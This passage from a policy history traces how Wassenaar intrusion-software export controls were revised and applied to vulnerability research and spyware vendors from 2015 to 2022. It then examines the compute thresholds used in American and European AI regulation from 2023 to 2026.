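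Symantec, which made fewer than a dozen licence filings a year, estimated that under the draft rule it would need about a thousand new licences at first, and that collecting the information for a new application would take six months. BIS had estimated 58 minutes, but only for completing its standard application form. Symantec's estimate included the work of classifying its products and research before anyone could fill in the form.

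At the U.S. House of Representatives hearing, Cristin Goodwin of Microsoft estimated the licences the company would need at three, four or five for each of the thousand or more vulnerability reports it received each year. This is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because it assumes that every report would contain controlled technology and ignores the exclusion for material that the parties intend to publish. Mulholland described how VMware had corrected a faulty public test for a serious flaw within hours in 2014, and argued that a licence requirement would have stretched this to many days. But if VMware had posted the corrected test for anyone to use, the test would have counted as published and needed no licence.

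Mulholland also told the hearing that researchers facing a licence requirement might give up, sell their findings on the black market, or publish everything to avoid the requirement. If they published, attackers would learn of a flaw at the same moment as VMware.

### Harm that companies reported

The American draft never took effect, so any harm had to come from other countries' rules or from companies acting in advance. The best-documented case is from Japan. Hewlett-Packard's Zero Day Initiative sponsored Mobile Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers break into phones in front of an audience. The company bought the flaws they used and immediately passed the details to the phones' makers. In September 2015 the organiser, Ruiu, announced in *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)* that Hewlett-Packard would not take part that November because of Japan's version of the Wassenaar controls. He called the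 withdrawal the "first bona fide research casualty" of the new wording.

HP confirmed that it withdrew because of the complexity of obtaining import and export licences in real time, according to SC Media's *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement*. Jewel Timpe, who managed threat research at HP, told the security news site Threatpost that there was "no clear path" to transferring research quickly during the contest without breaking the rules. Reports put HP's legal costs at more than a million dollars. Timpe would not confirm the figure, but Ruiu insisted it was accurate.

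HP had sponsored the sister contest in Vancouver that spring and planned to return the next year because Canada, which had also adopted the controls, had clearer rules. McGuire described Japan's rules as generous, with exemptions for nearly any cybersecurity product or research. If she was right, HP may have withdrawn from an activity that Japan would have allowed, because its lawyers could not be sure of that in time. The interruption was temporary. In *Mobile Pwn2Own 2017 Returns to Tokyo*, Gorenc (2017) announced a contest for that November with more than $500,000 in prizes.

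The other reports are less specific. McGuire told the hearing that Symantec was holding up a product it had already released in one country while its lawyers worked out what to do. She added that other American companies, on legal advice, were pulling back from international research, but she didn't name them. In oral testimony, no industry witness identified a particular flaw that had gone unreported because of the controls.

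This is good evidence that unclear rules can lead a large company to suspend useful work, but weak evidence that research declined more widely or for long. The companies that testified had a commercial interest in describing the burden as heavy. But researchers who decide not to report a flaw leave no record, and independent researchers without lawyers were the most likely to make that choice. The documented cases may therefore understate the effect, though we can't tell from them by how much.

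### The same text in Europe

Privacy International thought most of the press coverage was wrong. It replied that the draft did not restrict researching, developing or selling exploits, and that researchers would not need a licence to report a flaw. BIS officials had told the group the same and added that an American could present an exploit at a conference in Germany without a licence. But the group also wrote that the draft lacked "strong and clear protections" for research, and urged researchers to submit comments. After the FAQ appeared, it acknowledged that the rule would cover some penetration-testing products and some unpublished technology. Its initial reply was correct about exploits but did not answer the complaint about the explanations that accompany them.

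Privacy International could point to Europe, where EU members had applied the Wassenaar entries since the start of 2015. British officials told the group that their controls did not restrict vulnerability research, and that nobody needed a licence to report a flaw, whether or not it was already known. Britain also did not control vulnerability scanners, iPhone unlocking tools or fuzzers, which feed a program random or malformed input to make it fail. Some spyware companies applied for licences. German authorities confirmed that they had received requests, and Hacking Team said it was complying. The French company Vupen, which sold exploits to governments, maintained that the rules covered all exploits, but it never explained this interpretation to Privacy International.

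Van Diepen, a senior State Department official, told Congress that most other members had applied the control for more than a year "without apparent controversy", and argued from this that the text was workable (*Statement of Vann H. Van Diepen*, 2016). Ganzer put the number of members that had applied it at 31.

The industry witnesses offered a different explanation. Goodwin said that 81 percent of the world's security companies were in the United States, and Mulholland argued that the other countries had few companies for the rules to hurt. Some governments also enforced the controls lightly. According to McGuire, Italy had given Hacking Team a global licence, which let the company keep selling its tools to many of the governments that the control was meant to stop from getting them.

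Differences in the rules mattered too. Britain said that the control did not affect vulnerability research, while BIS included "proprietary research" in its draft and removed the mass-market exemption that the Wassenaar text allowed. Wolf told the hearing that no other government had published a proposed rule and asked industry to comment on it, so companies and researchers elsewhere may have objected less partly because nobody had asked them. The European experience shows that a government could apply the 2013 text without requiring a licence for every vulnerability report. But researchers there depended on officials continuing to read the text narrowly, and HP's withdrawal from the Tokyo contest suggests that not every company was willing to rely on officials doing so.

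### The decision to renegotiate

BIS abandoned the draft soon after the comment period closed in July 2015 and spent the following months meeting with companies and other agencies. By January 2016 Van Diepen conceded that the draft had "missed the mark". Wolf said only that BIS would not adopt it as a final rule, and he left open the possibility of a second draft with clearer definitions and more exceptions.

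The companies wanted the United States to go back to Wassenaar instead, because new American exceptions would apply only to exports from the United States. More than half of the flaws that outsiders reported to VMware in 2015 came from people or organisations in Wassenaar countries, whose own governments decided what they could send. McGuire argued that no technical wording could solve the problem, because attackers and defenders use tools with the same functions and differ only in their intent. Symantec favoured criminal law and sanctions, which can target people who misuse the tools.

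In December 2015, 125 members of Congress sided with the companies, signing a letter to Susan Rice, the president's national security adviser, which warned that the proposed controls could seriously hinder national security. The State Department was more reluctant to seek changes to the international text, which required the consent of all 41 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement. Van Diepen expected countries already applying the controls to ask why the Americans were having problems when they had none. He wanted to find out how those countries had managed before seeking a change.

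The Obama administration's decision to renegotiate the controls became public on 29 February 2016. Langevin (2016), a Democrat from Rhode Island who had helped to organise the December letter, told the House of Representatives about it in *Renegotiation of Wassenaar Arrangement Intrusion Software Controls*. American officials had little time, because Wassenaar members had to submit proposals in March for a decision in December.

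## 2016–2022: The revised text and what the controls achieved

### Renegotiating the 2013 entries

In March 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker wrote to industry representatives that the United States would not adopt the 2013 controls on intrusion software. According to Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States*, she also promised that American officials would argue for changes at the coming Wassenaar meetings. Hinck's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (2018) reports that they aimed that year to remove the controls altogether.

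This time, two people who handled vulnerability reports professionally advised the US delegation. They were Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, and Iain Mulholland, who had testified to Congress about VMware's experience. Neither represented a government department. Moussouris wrote in *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*, published in The Hill, that they both attended every working meeting of technical experts from June 2016 until the vote in December 2017. Industry supported the effort, and in April 2017 the software trade association BSA (2017) welcomed the US decision to raise the subject again that year.

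The members kept the controls but changed the text in two rounds.

| Clause | 2013 wording | Revised wording | Year agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of intrusion software | Evades monitoring or defeats protections, and extracts data, modifies data or diverts a program | No change | None |
| 4.A.5 and 4.D.4, equipment and software | For the generation, operation or delivery of intrusion software, or communication with it | For the generation, command and control, or delivery of intrusion software | 2016 |
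| 4.D.4, software | No exclusion for updates | Excludes software limited to authorised updates | 2017 |
| 4.E.1.a and 4.E.1.c, technology | No exclusion for defensive work | Excludes vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response | 2017 |
| 4.E.1, compliance | No equivalent note | Governments may still check that exporters qualify for the exclusion | 2017 |

The "command and control" wording almost certainly dates from 2016, although BIS and Hinck both place it in 2017 and Hinck writes that the 2016 talks failed. The Wassenaar Arrangement's summary of its 2016 changes lists an amendment to the main text of 4.A.5 and 4.D.4 for intrusion software, but doesn't quote the amended words. Its 2017 summary lists only new notes and definitions. The Americans had failed to get the controls removed, and they returned in 2017 to seek the exemptions.

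### What the new wording changed

Command and control is the security industry's term for directing malware on other machines and collecting what it sends back. The old wording on communication seemed to cover the programs that security companies use to study captured malware. There is a good case that programs that only observe the malware fall outside the new wording.

The new wording still covers FinSpy's console and can also cover penetration-testing frameworks. BIS acknowledges in its *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) that much testing software is specially designed to deliver and control intrusion software. The new wording also keeps the word "generation", so a program that writes exploits automatically may still need a licence, even if it is built for defenders.

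The exclusion for updates deals with much of the hot-patching problem. According to Dechert's *Export Controls* (2017), the update must operate only with the authorisation of the owner or administrator of the receiving system, and the updated program must not be intrusion software or a tool for generating, controlling or delivering it. A program that repairs a running server with the administrator's permission can meet both conditions. A general library for rewriting programs in memory, like Microsoft's Detours, can't easily qualify, because the exclusion applies only to products designed for and limited to updates.

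The 2017 notes on technology matter more to researchers. They define vulnerability disclosure as identifying, reporting or communicating a flaw to those responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. They define cyber incident response as exchanging necessary information about an incident with those responsible for remedying it or coordinating the remedy. Neither definition requires anyone to publish the information later.

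The Wassenaar exemption for these two purposes covers technology but not software or equipment. Defenders shutting down a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, could explain to colleagues abroad how its control program worked without a licence, but might still need one to send them a copy. Each government had to decide whether to fill that gap in its own law. Moussouris described the exemption too broadly when she wrote that cross-border sharing for these purposes no longer needed a licence under the Wassenaar text, and gave the exchange of command-and-control software during a botnet shutdown as an example.

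Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, praised the agreement in a statement to CyberScoop. Hinck was more cautious, pointing out that the broad definition of intrusion software remained and that it was unclear how the changes helped makers of legitimate tools not used for disclosure or incident response.

### The American rule of 2021

BIS took almost four more years to put the revised entries into American law. It published them in October 2021 in the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021) as an interim final rule, which takes effect on a set date while the agency keeps collecting comments. The Commerce Department said it wanted to "help ensure that U.S. companies are not fueling authoritarian practices", according to the law firm Wiley's *Commerce Department Issues Long-Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity, Hacking Tools* (2021).

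BIS had planned to apply the rule from January 2022, but it took effect on 7 March. In May BIS issued the final version, which finalised changes to the new licence exception and related definitions in response to comments, according to KPMG's *U.S. final rule, information security controls of cybersecurity items* (2022).

The rule's basic licence requirement is nearly the same as in the abandoned 2015 draft. According to Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls to Combat Malicious Cyber Activities*, the items in the intrusion-software entries need a licence for every destination except Canada unless an exception applies. The main difference is that BIS added a broad exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). ACE also covers software and equipment, so it fills much of the gap left by the Wassenaar exemption.

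Access to ACE depends on the recipient's country and whether the recipient is part of a government. The table summarises the conditions for intrusion-software items in eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, the text in force in August 2026.

| Recipient's country | Private recipient | Government recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Most countries, including Japan and India | Allowed | Allowed |
| On the lists for nuclear, chemical, biological or missile concerns only (groups D:2 to D:4), such as Israel | Allowed | Not allowed, with narrow exceptions |
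| On the lists for national security concerns or a US arms embargo (D:1 or D:5), such as China | Allowed for favoured recipients, or for disclosure and incident response | Not allowed, with narrow exceptions for Cyprus |
| Under the strictest restrictions (E:1 or E:2), such as Iran and Cuba | Not allowed | Not allowed |

The favoured recipients are subsidiaries of American companies, financial firms, insurers, and civilian medical institutions. The narrow exceptions for governments apply to Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan. For example, they let an exporter send items to a national incident response team to deal with an attack or fix a flaw.

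"Government end user" here includes national and local agencies, state research institutes, and anyone acting on a government's behalf. It also includes a telephone company, internet provider or airport if a government controls at least 25 percent of its voting shares or can appoint most of its board. But a bank or hospital that qualifies as a favoured recipient doesn't count, even if the state owns it.

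An exporter also can't use ACE for any export if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system without authorisation from the system's owner, operator or administrator. The test depends on consent, which the 2013 definition left out. A company selling a testing framework to a consultancy can expect the consultancy's clients to agree to the tests, but one selling a spyware console to the police knows that the targets haven't agreed, so it can't use ACE even if the police are in a friendly democracy.

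### The Chicago disclosure under the new rule

The researcher in Chicago can now send the Japanese manufacturer both the exploit and a private explanation of how it defeats the router's protections. The exploit is still uncontrolled, and the explanation falls outside the technology entry because the manufacturer is responsible for fixing the flaw. BIS confirms that the researcher needs no permission even if the two sides agree never to publish. The 2015 draft would have required a licence for the private explanation, which was one of its worst faults.

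The exclusion also covers most of the work that follows a report. It applies when VMware's American engineers analyse an unpublished flaw with the team in India that is writing the patch, because that team is responsible for the fix. BIS also names bug-bounty organisers as eligible recipients, so an American researcher could send them technical details without a licence if they were coordinating the repair. Hewlett-Packard's lawyers had been unsure about this kind of transfer in Tokyo, where Japanese officials would still have to decide how their own law applied.

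The researcher's colleague in India has no part in fixing the router, and BIS says that sharing for general research doesn't count as vulnerability disclosure if the recipient isn't responsible for the repair. A private explanation of how to build the exploit therefore remains controlled technology. But India is outside the restricted country groups, so the researcher can rely on ACE to email the explanation there or show it to the colleague during a visit to Chicago.

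The researcher would need a licence to email the explanation, for general research, to a Chinese colleague at a private company in Shanghai. Showing it to the same person in Chicago would not require one, because ACE's restriction on private recipients does not apply to deemed exports. If the colleague worked for a Chinese state research institute, the researcher would need a licence in both places.

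Companies can test their own networks more easily as well. Under ACE, an American company can send a testing tool to its office in Japan or a subsidiary in China. Many commercial tools won't need ACE because they contain working encryption, and BIS leaves such products under the older encryption entry. That entry has its own exceptions, which the 2015 draft would have taken away. A tester can also run software from an American server without exporting it, or take it abroad temporarily on a laptop under an exception for tools of the trade. Installing it on a foreign client's network can still be an export.

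### Where exporters still need advice

The rule works less well when a government is involved. Law360's *Applying Commerce Dept's New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (2022) points out that ACE has no general allowance for vulnerability disclosure to government end users in the listed countries, while the exclusion for technology applies to every kind of recipient. If the faulty router belongs to a Chinese state telephone company, the researcher can explain the flaw to the company's engineers so they can fix it, but would need a licence to send them a controlled tool to test the repair.

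BIS gives a harder example in its FAQ. An American security professional agrees to train the incident response staff of a private partner company in a D:1 country, then learns that a few local officials and their technical consultants will also attend. The partner's staff can receive controlled material under ACE. The officials and consultants can't, because they act for the government. The trainer needs a licence if the session will reveal controlled material to either group.

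The exemption also depends on judgements about purpose. Teaching a foreign company's defenders to find and fix exploitable flaws can qualify, but not teaching a foreign organisation to exploit the same flaws for offensive operations. BIS advises exporters to consider who is receiving the training, why, what they will learn and how they will use it. It also says that a private customer in China can receive a testing tool under the exemption only if the customer is responsible for fixing a flaw or handling an incident and the export serves that work. Improving the customer's security is not enough on its own.

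DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) concluded that ACE depended so heavily on the facts of each case that it would be useful for only "a narrow subset of export transactions". That seems too pessimistic for researchers and companies dealing with Europe, Japan or India, where almost any recipient qualifies. It better describes the position of a company with Chinese customers or state-owned partners. Akin Gump's lawyers thought the exception broad, but still ranked these provisions among the most complicated in American export law. An independent researcher may therefore need legal advice even when no licence is necessary.

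The controls deliberately exclude intrusion software itself, which creates another difficulty. A program installed on a target device can meet the definition of intrusion software and also direct other malware. BIS treats such a program as intrusion software, so the entry for command-and-control tools does not cover it. This protects people who exchange malware samples, but it might also encourage a vendor to move functions from the console into the spyware.

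### European law and the Pegasus cases

The European Union had applied the controls since 2015 and concentrated on strengthening them. Its recast Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 gave governments a way to control surveillance products that the Wassenaar list does not cover. *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls to Transfers of Commercial Cyber Intrusion Capabilities* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2026) explains that Article 5 applies to unlisted cyber-surveillance items that may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. The licence requirement takes effect when an authority tells the exporter that it needs a licence, or when the exporter asks.

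The regulation defines these items as dual-use products specially designed for the covert surveillance of people through data from information and telecommunication systems. The European test therefore requires covertness, which British officials had mentioned in 2013 but the Wassenaar definition left out. An exploit report to a router manufacturer falls outside this definition because it isn't designed for covert surveillance.

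EU governments must also weigh human rights when they consider licences to export dual-use items to foreign armies, police forces and similar bodies. They must refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that the buyer might use the item for internal repression or other serious violations. The Wassenaar Arrangement recommends a comparable assessment for conventional weapons but not for dual-use goods.

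In the same year, the Pegasus Project exposed the limits of these rules. It reported that several EU member states had apparently used products from NSO Group, the Israeli company that makes the Pegasus spyware. Korzak notes that they did so without triggering export controls. The European Parliament set up a committee of inquiry, known as PEGA, which found in 2023 that several governments inside and outside the EU had used Pegasus in violation of EU law.

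These findings are strong evidence that export controls didn't prevent abuse, but weaker evidence that European licensing officials failed at their job. When an EU government buys from an Israeli company, it is importing the product, so the export decision is Israel's. European export law doesn't regulate how that government then uses the product at home. Preventing the abuse inside the EU would have required controls on purchase and use.

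### Hacking Team and FinFisher

Licensing could restrict vendors based in countries that applied the controls. In 2016 Italy's economic development ministry revoked Hacking Team's global licence, so the company had to seek permission for individual sales outside the EU. The ministry acted only after intruders had published Hacking Team's files. The company survived, and in 2019 a new owner made it part of Memento Labs.

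In 2019 campaign groups filed a criminal complaint accusing FinFisher, by then based in Munich, of exporting its spyware without a licence. Researchers had found the spyware on a fake website aimed at supporters of the Turkish opposition. Prosecutors searched FinFisher's premises in 2020, and the company filed for insolvency in early 2022. In 2023 the prosecutors charged four former managers over an alleged unlicensed sale to Turkey.

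Before 2015, authorities might have had to base such a case on the product's encryption. Under the new entries, they could ask directly whether the company had a licence to export spyware. But they relied on outsiders to find the evidence, and the searches came years after the alleged sale. A vendor that ignored the licence requirement could sell software for a long time before anyone noticed.

Neither case shows how many sales the controls prevented. A company may drop a deal because it expects a refusal, or a customer may turn to another supplier. Licensing data would help, but Korzak writes that governments still need to collect records of applications, approvals and refusals systematically and make them accessible. Bromley and Brockmann explain that EU members exchange information on all their licensing decisions for dual-use items, while Wassenaar members share only refusals of sales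 to non-members. Officials therefore have more information about the trade than the public does, but they too lack information about much of it.

### Moving to another licensing authority

A company that expects a refusal in one country can export from another. Korzak calls this "jurisdictional arbitrage" and considers it easy, although her article doesn't name a vendor that moved because of the 2013 entries.

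The destination may have export controls of its own. Bromley and Brockmann count at least 22 states outside the Wassenaar Arrangement and the EU that apply the dual-use list of one or the other, including Israel, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but they mistakenly include Cyprus, an EU member, so their list supports a count of 21. We can infer little from a state's adoption of a list about how it interprets the list or how often it refuses a sale.

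Hinck reports that Israeli law adopts Wassenaar controls automatically, and that in early 2016 the government tried to define intrusion software more strictly. A few months later, it instead substantially reduced the licensing requirements. Korzak describes the resulting controls as less stringent than those agreed at Wassenaar in 2013. Israeli spyware companies thus worked under a licensing system, but their government had chosen to make its rules looser.

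Governments inside the Wassenaar Arrangement also interpret the entries differently, require different levels of evidence before refusing a sale, and vary in their willingness to refuse at all. Greece, a member of both the EU and the arrangement, acknowledged in 2022 that it had licensed the spyware vendor Intellexa to export to Madagascar. A company may not need to move outside the arrangement's member countries if it can find a permissive licensing authority in one of them.

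Vendors can also change the product. Bromley and Brockmann cite reports of companies exporting digital forensics tools, which extract data from seized phones and computers, without a licence because the tools didn't meet the list's technical standards. The EU's Article 5 can apply to such products, but only if an official or the exporter recognises the risk before the sale.

### Failure or leverage

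Korzak draws three lessons from this history. The first is that export officials have to balance more interests than they used to. They once weighed the profits from a sale against national or international security. The dispute over intrusion software added the needs of people who defend computer networks, and the campaign against spyware added human rights. Governments weigh these interests differently. Human rights drove the European reforms, while competition with China has driven much of the American interest in export controls.

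Korzak's second lesson is that governments should use several measures at once, so that a dispute over one doesn't stop progress on the rest. In this case, the United States applied the controls about seven years after the EU, which limited their effect during that time, and complaints from the security industry drowned out the original human-rights concerns in the American debate. The delay did produce a better text for defenders, but much of the delay might have been avoided if the negotiators had consulted people like Moussouris and Mulholland before 2013.

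The third lesson is that export controls have built-in limits. The Wassenaar entries cover a small part of the spyware market, not every country is a member, and each government applies the rules itself. The American version also leaves out exploits and hacking services. BIS says its regulations cover goods, software and technology, so a company that breaks into a target's phone for a client may export nothing that needs a licence.

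The controls largely failed in their original goal of keeping spyware away from governments that would abuse it. Abuse continued, some licensing authorities approved questionable buyers, and the best-known vendor of the following decade was in a country with looser rules. Some evidence supports the more modest claim that the controls gave governments leverage over spyware companies. Once the entries were in force, governments could require a company to identify its customers and ask permission to sell, withdraw that permission, and prosecute a company that sold without it. This worked only when the vendor was within a government's jurisdiction and officials were willing to act. In the Italian and German cases, they acted after outsiders had exposed the company.

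Governments can also act against a vendor without defining its software. In November 2021 the United States put NSO Group and another Israeli spyware company, Candiru, on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. It later added financial sanctions on spyware companies and visa restrictions on people in the trade. These measures do not place the same burden on every penetration tester, but officials have to identify the company first, and its owners can try to continue under another name.

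In 2024, France and Britain, whose proposals had led to the 2013 controls, launched the Pall Mall Process. Its voluntary code of practice commits governments to use export controls alongside other measures and to look for gaps in their coverage. The code covers "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities" but doesn't define them. Bromley and Brockmann list 27 states that have endorsed it, including the United States, Italy and Greece, but not Israel.

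## 2023–2026: Training compute as the trigger for AI rules

The diplomats who wrote the intrusion-software entries tried to describe what a tool does, and governments spent years correcting the description. In 2023, officials in Washington and Brussels began settling rules for the most capable AI models. These models can do too many things to list, so the officials chose compute thresholds instead. Most of the later American laws and bills copied the approach, and often the same threshold.

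### The case for counting compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) is the most careful defence of these thresholds. It argues that training compute is the best first filter for finding general-purpose models that deserve a closer look, but a poor basis for deciding which safeguards those models need.

Their case is partly practical. Because developers can estimate training compute in advance, a regulator can ask for precautions, such as protecting the weights against theft, while training is still under way. A model's capabilities can be tested only once it exists, and a developer may be able to lower its score on a particular benchmark without making it much less capable. Training compute is harder to manipulate because a developer using the same methods with less compute generally gets a weaker model. The company that rents out the processors can also confirm the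 amount of computation without seeing the training data or the model's design.

A compute threshold also spares small developers, because few universities or startups could afford a training run large enough to cross it. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, the computing for a final training run cost about $7 million at 10²⁵ operations and about $70 million at 10²⁶. This protection was weakening over time, because the amount of computation a dollar bought was doubling roughly every two years.

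The rest of the case depends on a chain of correlations. Models trained with more compute make smaller errors in predicting text, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Models with smaller errors tend to be more capable, and can therefore do more damage if someone misuses them or if they fail while many people rely on them. Heim and Koessler accept that every link is imperfect and call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They therefore want the threshold to trigger mainly inexpensive duties, such as notifying a regulator and testing the model, and want the test results to determine the safeguards. European law already treats online platforms this way, requiring those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create.

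They also concede that some models trained with little compute could be dangerous, and they expect other laws to deal with part of that problem. Their argument is sound for general-purpose models but applies poorly to a model trained for one hacking task, which can be much better at that task than its training compute would suggest.

The table lists the main rules that use a compute threshold, with the July 2026 text of a federal bill.

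| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Effect of passing it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, 2023 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the US government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ | Presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to test, reduce risks and report incidents | In force |
| US AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | 10²⁶, for unpublished weights | Export licence for the weights, with exceptions | BIS announced its rescission in May 2025 |
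| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶ | Transparency duties, heavier for large developers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | 10²⁶ | Similar to California's | Enacted, with effect from January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | 10²⁶ | Safety frameworks and audits, depending on the developer's size | Not law |

### The American order and its biology line

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies to tell the federal government when they planned to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights and share the results of safety tests. The 10²⁶ threshold was to apply until the Commerce Department defined fuller technical conditions.

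*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) found that no known model had crossed this threshold by the end of December 2024, while about 20 appeared to have crossed the European one. President Trump revoked the order three weeks later, on his first day in office, so the general threshold had very little practical effect.

The order also set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³ operations, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or the amino acid sequences of proteins. These models were far smaller than the leading chatbots, so a single threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed them. This is the clearest precedent for using compute to regulate small models based on the subject they are trained on.

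The order contained no equivalent for cyber models, although its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" named automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation as one of the dangers. That definition covered only models that were useful in a wide range of contexts and had at least tens of billions of parameters. Many small specialized models would have failed one or both of those tests.

A threshold for cyber models would also have been harder to write. An official can recognise a file of protein sequences, and few general chatbots train mainly on such files. But almost every language model trains on computer code, and attackers and defenders often study the same code. The word "primarily" would have caused trouble too. Suppose a developer takes a model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens of general text, and fine-tunes it on 1.5 billion tokens of exploit code.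 The exploit code makes up about one ten-thousandth of the model's total training data, so the model would not count as trained primarily on exploits.

A threshold of 10²³ operations without the condition about data would have been far too broad, covering many ordinary small chatbots and coding assistants. By the usual estimate, the original training of that 30-billion-parameter model took 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, and even an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same text would take 7.2 × 10²³.

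### Europe's presumption

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act's introductory recitals list offensive cyber capabilities among these risks. A model belongs in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced general-purpose models. A model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, but can argue that its model is an exception.

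The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to this class, on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. An annex lists what the Commission must consider, including the model's size and training data, its performance on benchmarks, how autonomously it can act, which tools it can use and how many people and businesses use it. None of the American rules in the table gives a regulator this power over an individual model. The Commission can also amend the threshold as training methods and hardware improve.

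This power could apply to a small model with unusual hacking ability, but there are two obstacles. First, the Commission can designate only general-purpose models. Under its July 2025 guidelines, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text or speech, or images or video from text, unless it can do only a narrow set of tasks. A fine-tuned language model that still answers ordinary questions would probably count, while one that had lost every ability except hacking might not. Second, a designated model must have capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A small model might match them at writing exploits but be much worse at everything else, and the Act is unclear on whether one exceptional skill is enough.

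Responsibility for such a model is also hard to assign. Under the same guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The new provider's duties cover only the modification. If the modifier can't find out the original's training compute, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ operations for any other. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but they show how the Commission intends to apply the Act.

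For the 30-billion-parameter model, a third of the original compute is 9 × 10²³ operations, enough to fine-tune it on 5 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning on the 1.5 billion tokens of exploit code takes only 2.7 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a three-thousandth of that amount. Even the lowest fallback figure, about 3.3 × 10²², is more than a hundred times what this fine-tuning requires. The person who gave the model its hacking ability would therefore not normally become a provider. The company that trained the original model would remain one, although it might never hear of the modified version. It is unclear whom the Commission would address if it wanted to designate that version.

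### A compute threshold on the export control list

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS put a compute threshold into an export control. The AI Diffusion Rule mainly concerned advanced chips, but it also created control-list entry 4E091 for the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The "E" stands for technology, so BIS classified these weights as technology rather than software. The rule would have required a licence to export them, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and close allies.

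The new entry was in the same category of the control list as the intrusion-software entries but used a very different test. An exporter of weights would have had to do little more than calculate the model's training compute, whereas an exporter of a testing framework has to judge what the product is specially designed to do. The rule left out open weights, in line with the older exclusion for published technology. BIS also left out private models less powerful than the best open one, since a foreign buyer could download something better.

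This control would not have covered a small cyber model, whether its developer published it or sold it privately to a single foreign customer. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule was due to take effect, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime.

### California and New York

California's legislature had tried a more elaborate definition in 2024 with Senate Bill 1047. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of over $10 million. As Pistillo and Villalobos explain, the bill had a separate category for derivatives, which included copies with less fine-tuning and copies combined with other software. An earlier draft would also have covered any model expected to perform as well as one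 trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. That test would have continued to cover equally capable models as training became more efficient, but developers would have had to predict a model's performance to know whether the law applied.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He warned that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous or more so. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

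According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), the legislature narrowed the bill to answer opponents' concerns. The amendments excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, removed the Attorney General's power to adjust one of the bill's definitions by regulation, and raised the revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million.

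The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, counts the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) together with that of the original training run. To qualify as a frontier model, a model must also be designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A model built only to find flaws in router software could fall outside that definition even if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations.

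Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says the law's core requirement is that each large developer publish a plan explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, such as attacks on power grids or financial systems. The law does not require a developer whose small model could help with such an attack to publish anything. California is still working out how to apply the law, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the state's choices will affect AI governance well beyond its borders.

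New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The act covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and, unusually, models made by distillation from them if the computing for the new model cost more than $5 million. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The provision accounted for smaller models gaining abilities from larger ones, although many small students cost much less than $5 million to train. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. By October 2026 Illinois had also enacted a frontier-AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

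### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress used the same number in a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that circulated in June 2026. The draft limited even the basic class of "frontier developers" to companies with more than $50 million in revenue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that California and New York use revenue only to identify the large developers within that class. A small company that trained a very large model would therefore have duties under the state laws but none under the draft.

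The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) grew out of that draft, and its sponsors introduced it in July. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and, like California's law, counts the developer's later fine-tuning toward that total. Its main duties apply to developers that have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The heaviest duties apply to those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

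The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes both a model's help with a cyber weapon and cyberattacks it carries out without meaningful human oversight. But the definition applies only to frontier models, so the same attack by a model below the threshold would not count.

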